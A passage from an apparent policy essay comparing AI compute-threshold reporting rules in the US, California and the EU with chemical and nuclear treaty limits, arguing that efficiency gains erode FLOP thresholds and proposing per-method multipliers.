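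The American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order also covered data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. In January 2024 the White House said it had used these powers to make developers report to the Commerce Department. That September the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to apply to no more than about fifteen companies, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The United States therefore had about a year of early reports and no lasting series from which to measure a trend.

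California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and describe each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious incidents to the office within fifteen days, or to a public authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents every year.

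Much of what regulators receive is confidential, so outsiders know more about what regulators are entitled to receive than about what they have received. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised a detailed safety report on each of their largest models, but the Act protects their trade secrets. Even complete files would be a poor basis for setting MIRI's thresholds, because they would cover a small number of very large models and some accidents, with no steady record of how much computation an ordinary developer needs to reach a given ability. Incident reports also come only after something has gone wrong.

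### Grams, kilotons and FLOP

A gram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, and a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. The chemical convention has changed its lists but still uses the quantities its drafters chose in the early 1990s. Inventing a more toxic agent doesn't make existing sarin stronger, and states can add the new agent to Schedule 1.

As training methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP became law in August 2024. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer two years later could match a 2024 model trained at that threshold with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to notify anyone.

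The earlier regimes also changed slowly, which did little harm when the units they measured kept the same significance. More than two years passed between the Salisbury attack and the new entries in Schedule 1. Over a delay that long, threefold annual progress would make a training threshold about twelve times weaker. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler that governments revise AI thresholds as often as every couple of months. No chemical or nuclear treaty has changed its limits nearly that often, and a council in which either of two rivals has a veto is unlikely to do so.

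The chemical schedules suggest a partial alternative, because their declaration thresholds differ by chemical. One kilogram of BZ requires a declaration, but a plant can make 30 tonnes of phosgene without one. The American order similarly set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general figure. A treaty could attach a multiplier to each method on the whitelist. If the technical body found that a method tripled efficiency, every FLOP used with it would count as three towards the thresholds, and the body could leave the thresholds unchanged. Changing a multiplier would still need approval, but the argument would be about a measurement that both governments could repeat. Multipliers would not help with undeclared methods, and a multiplier measured on small runs might be wrong for large ones.
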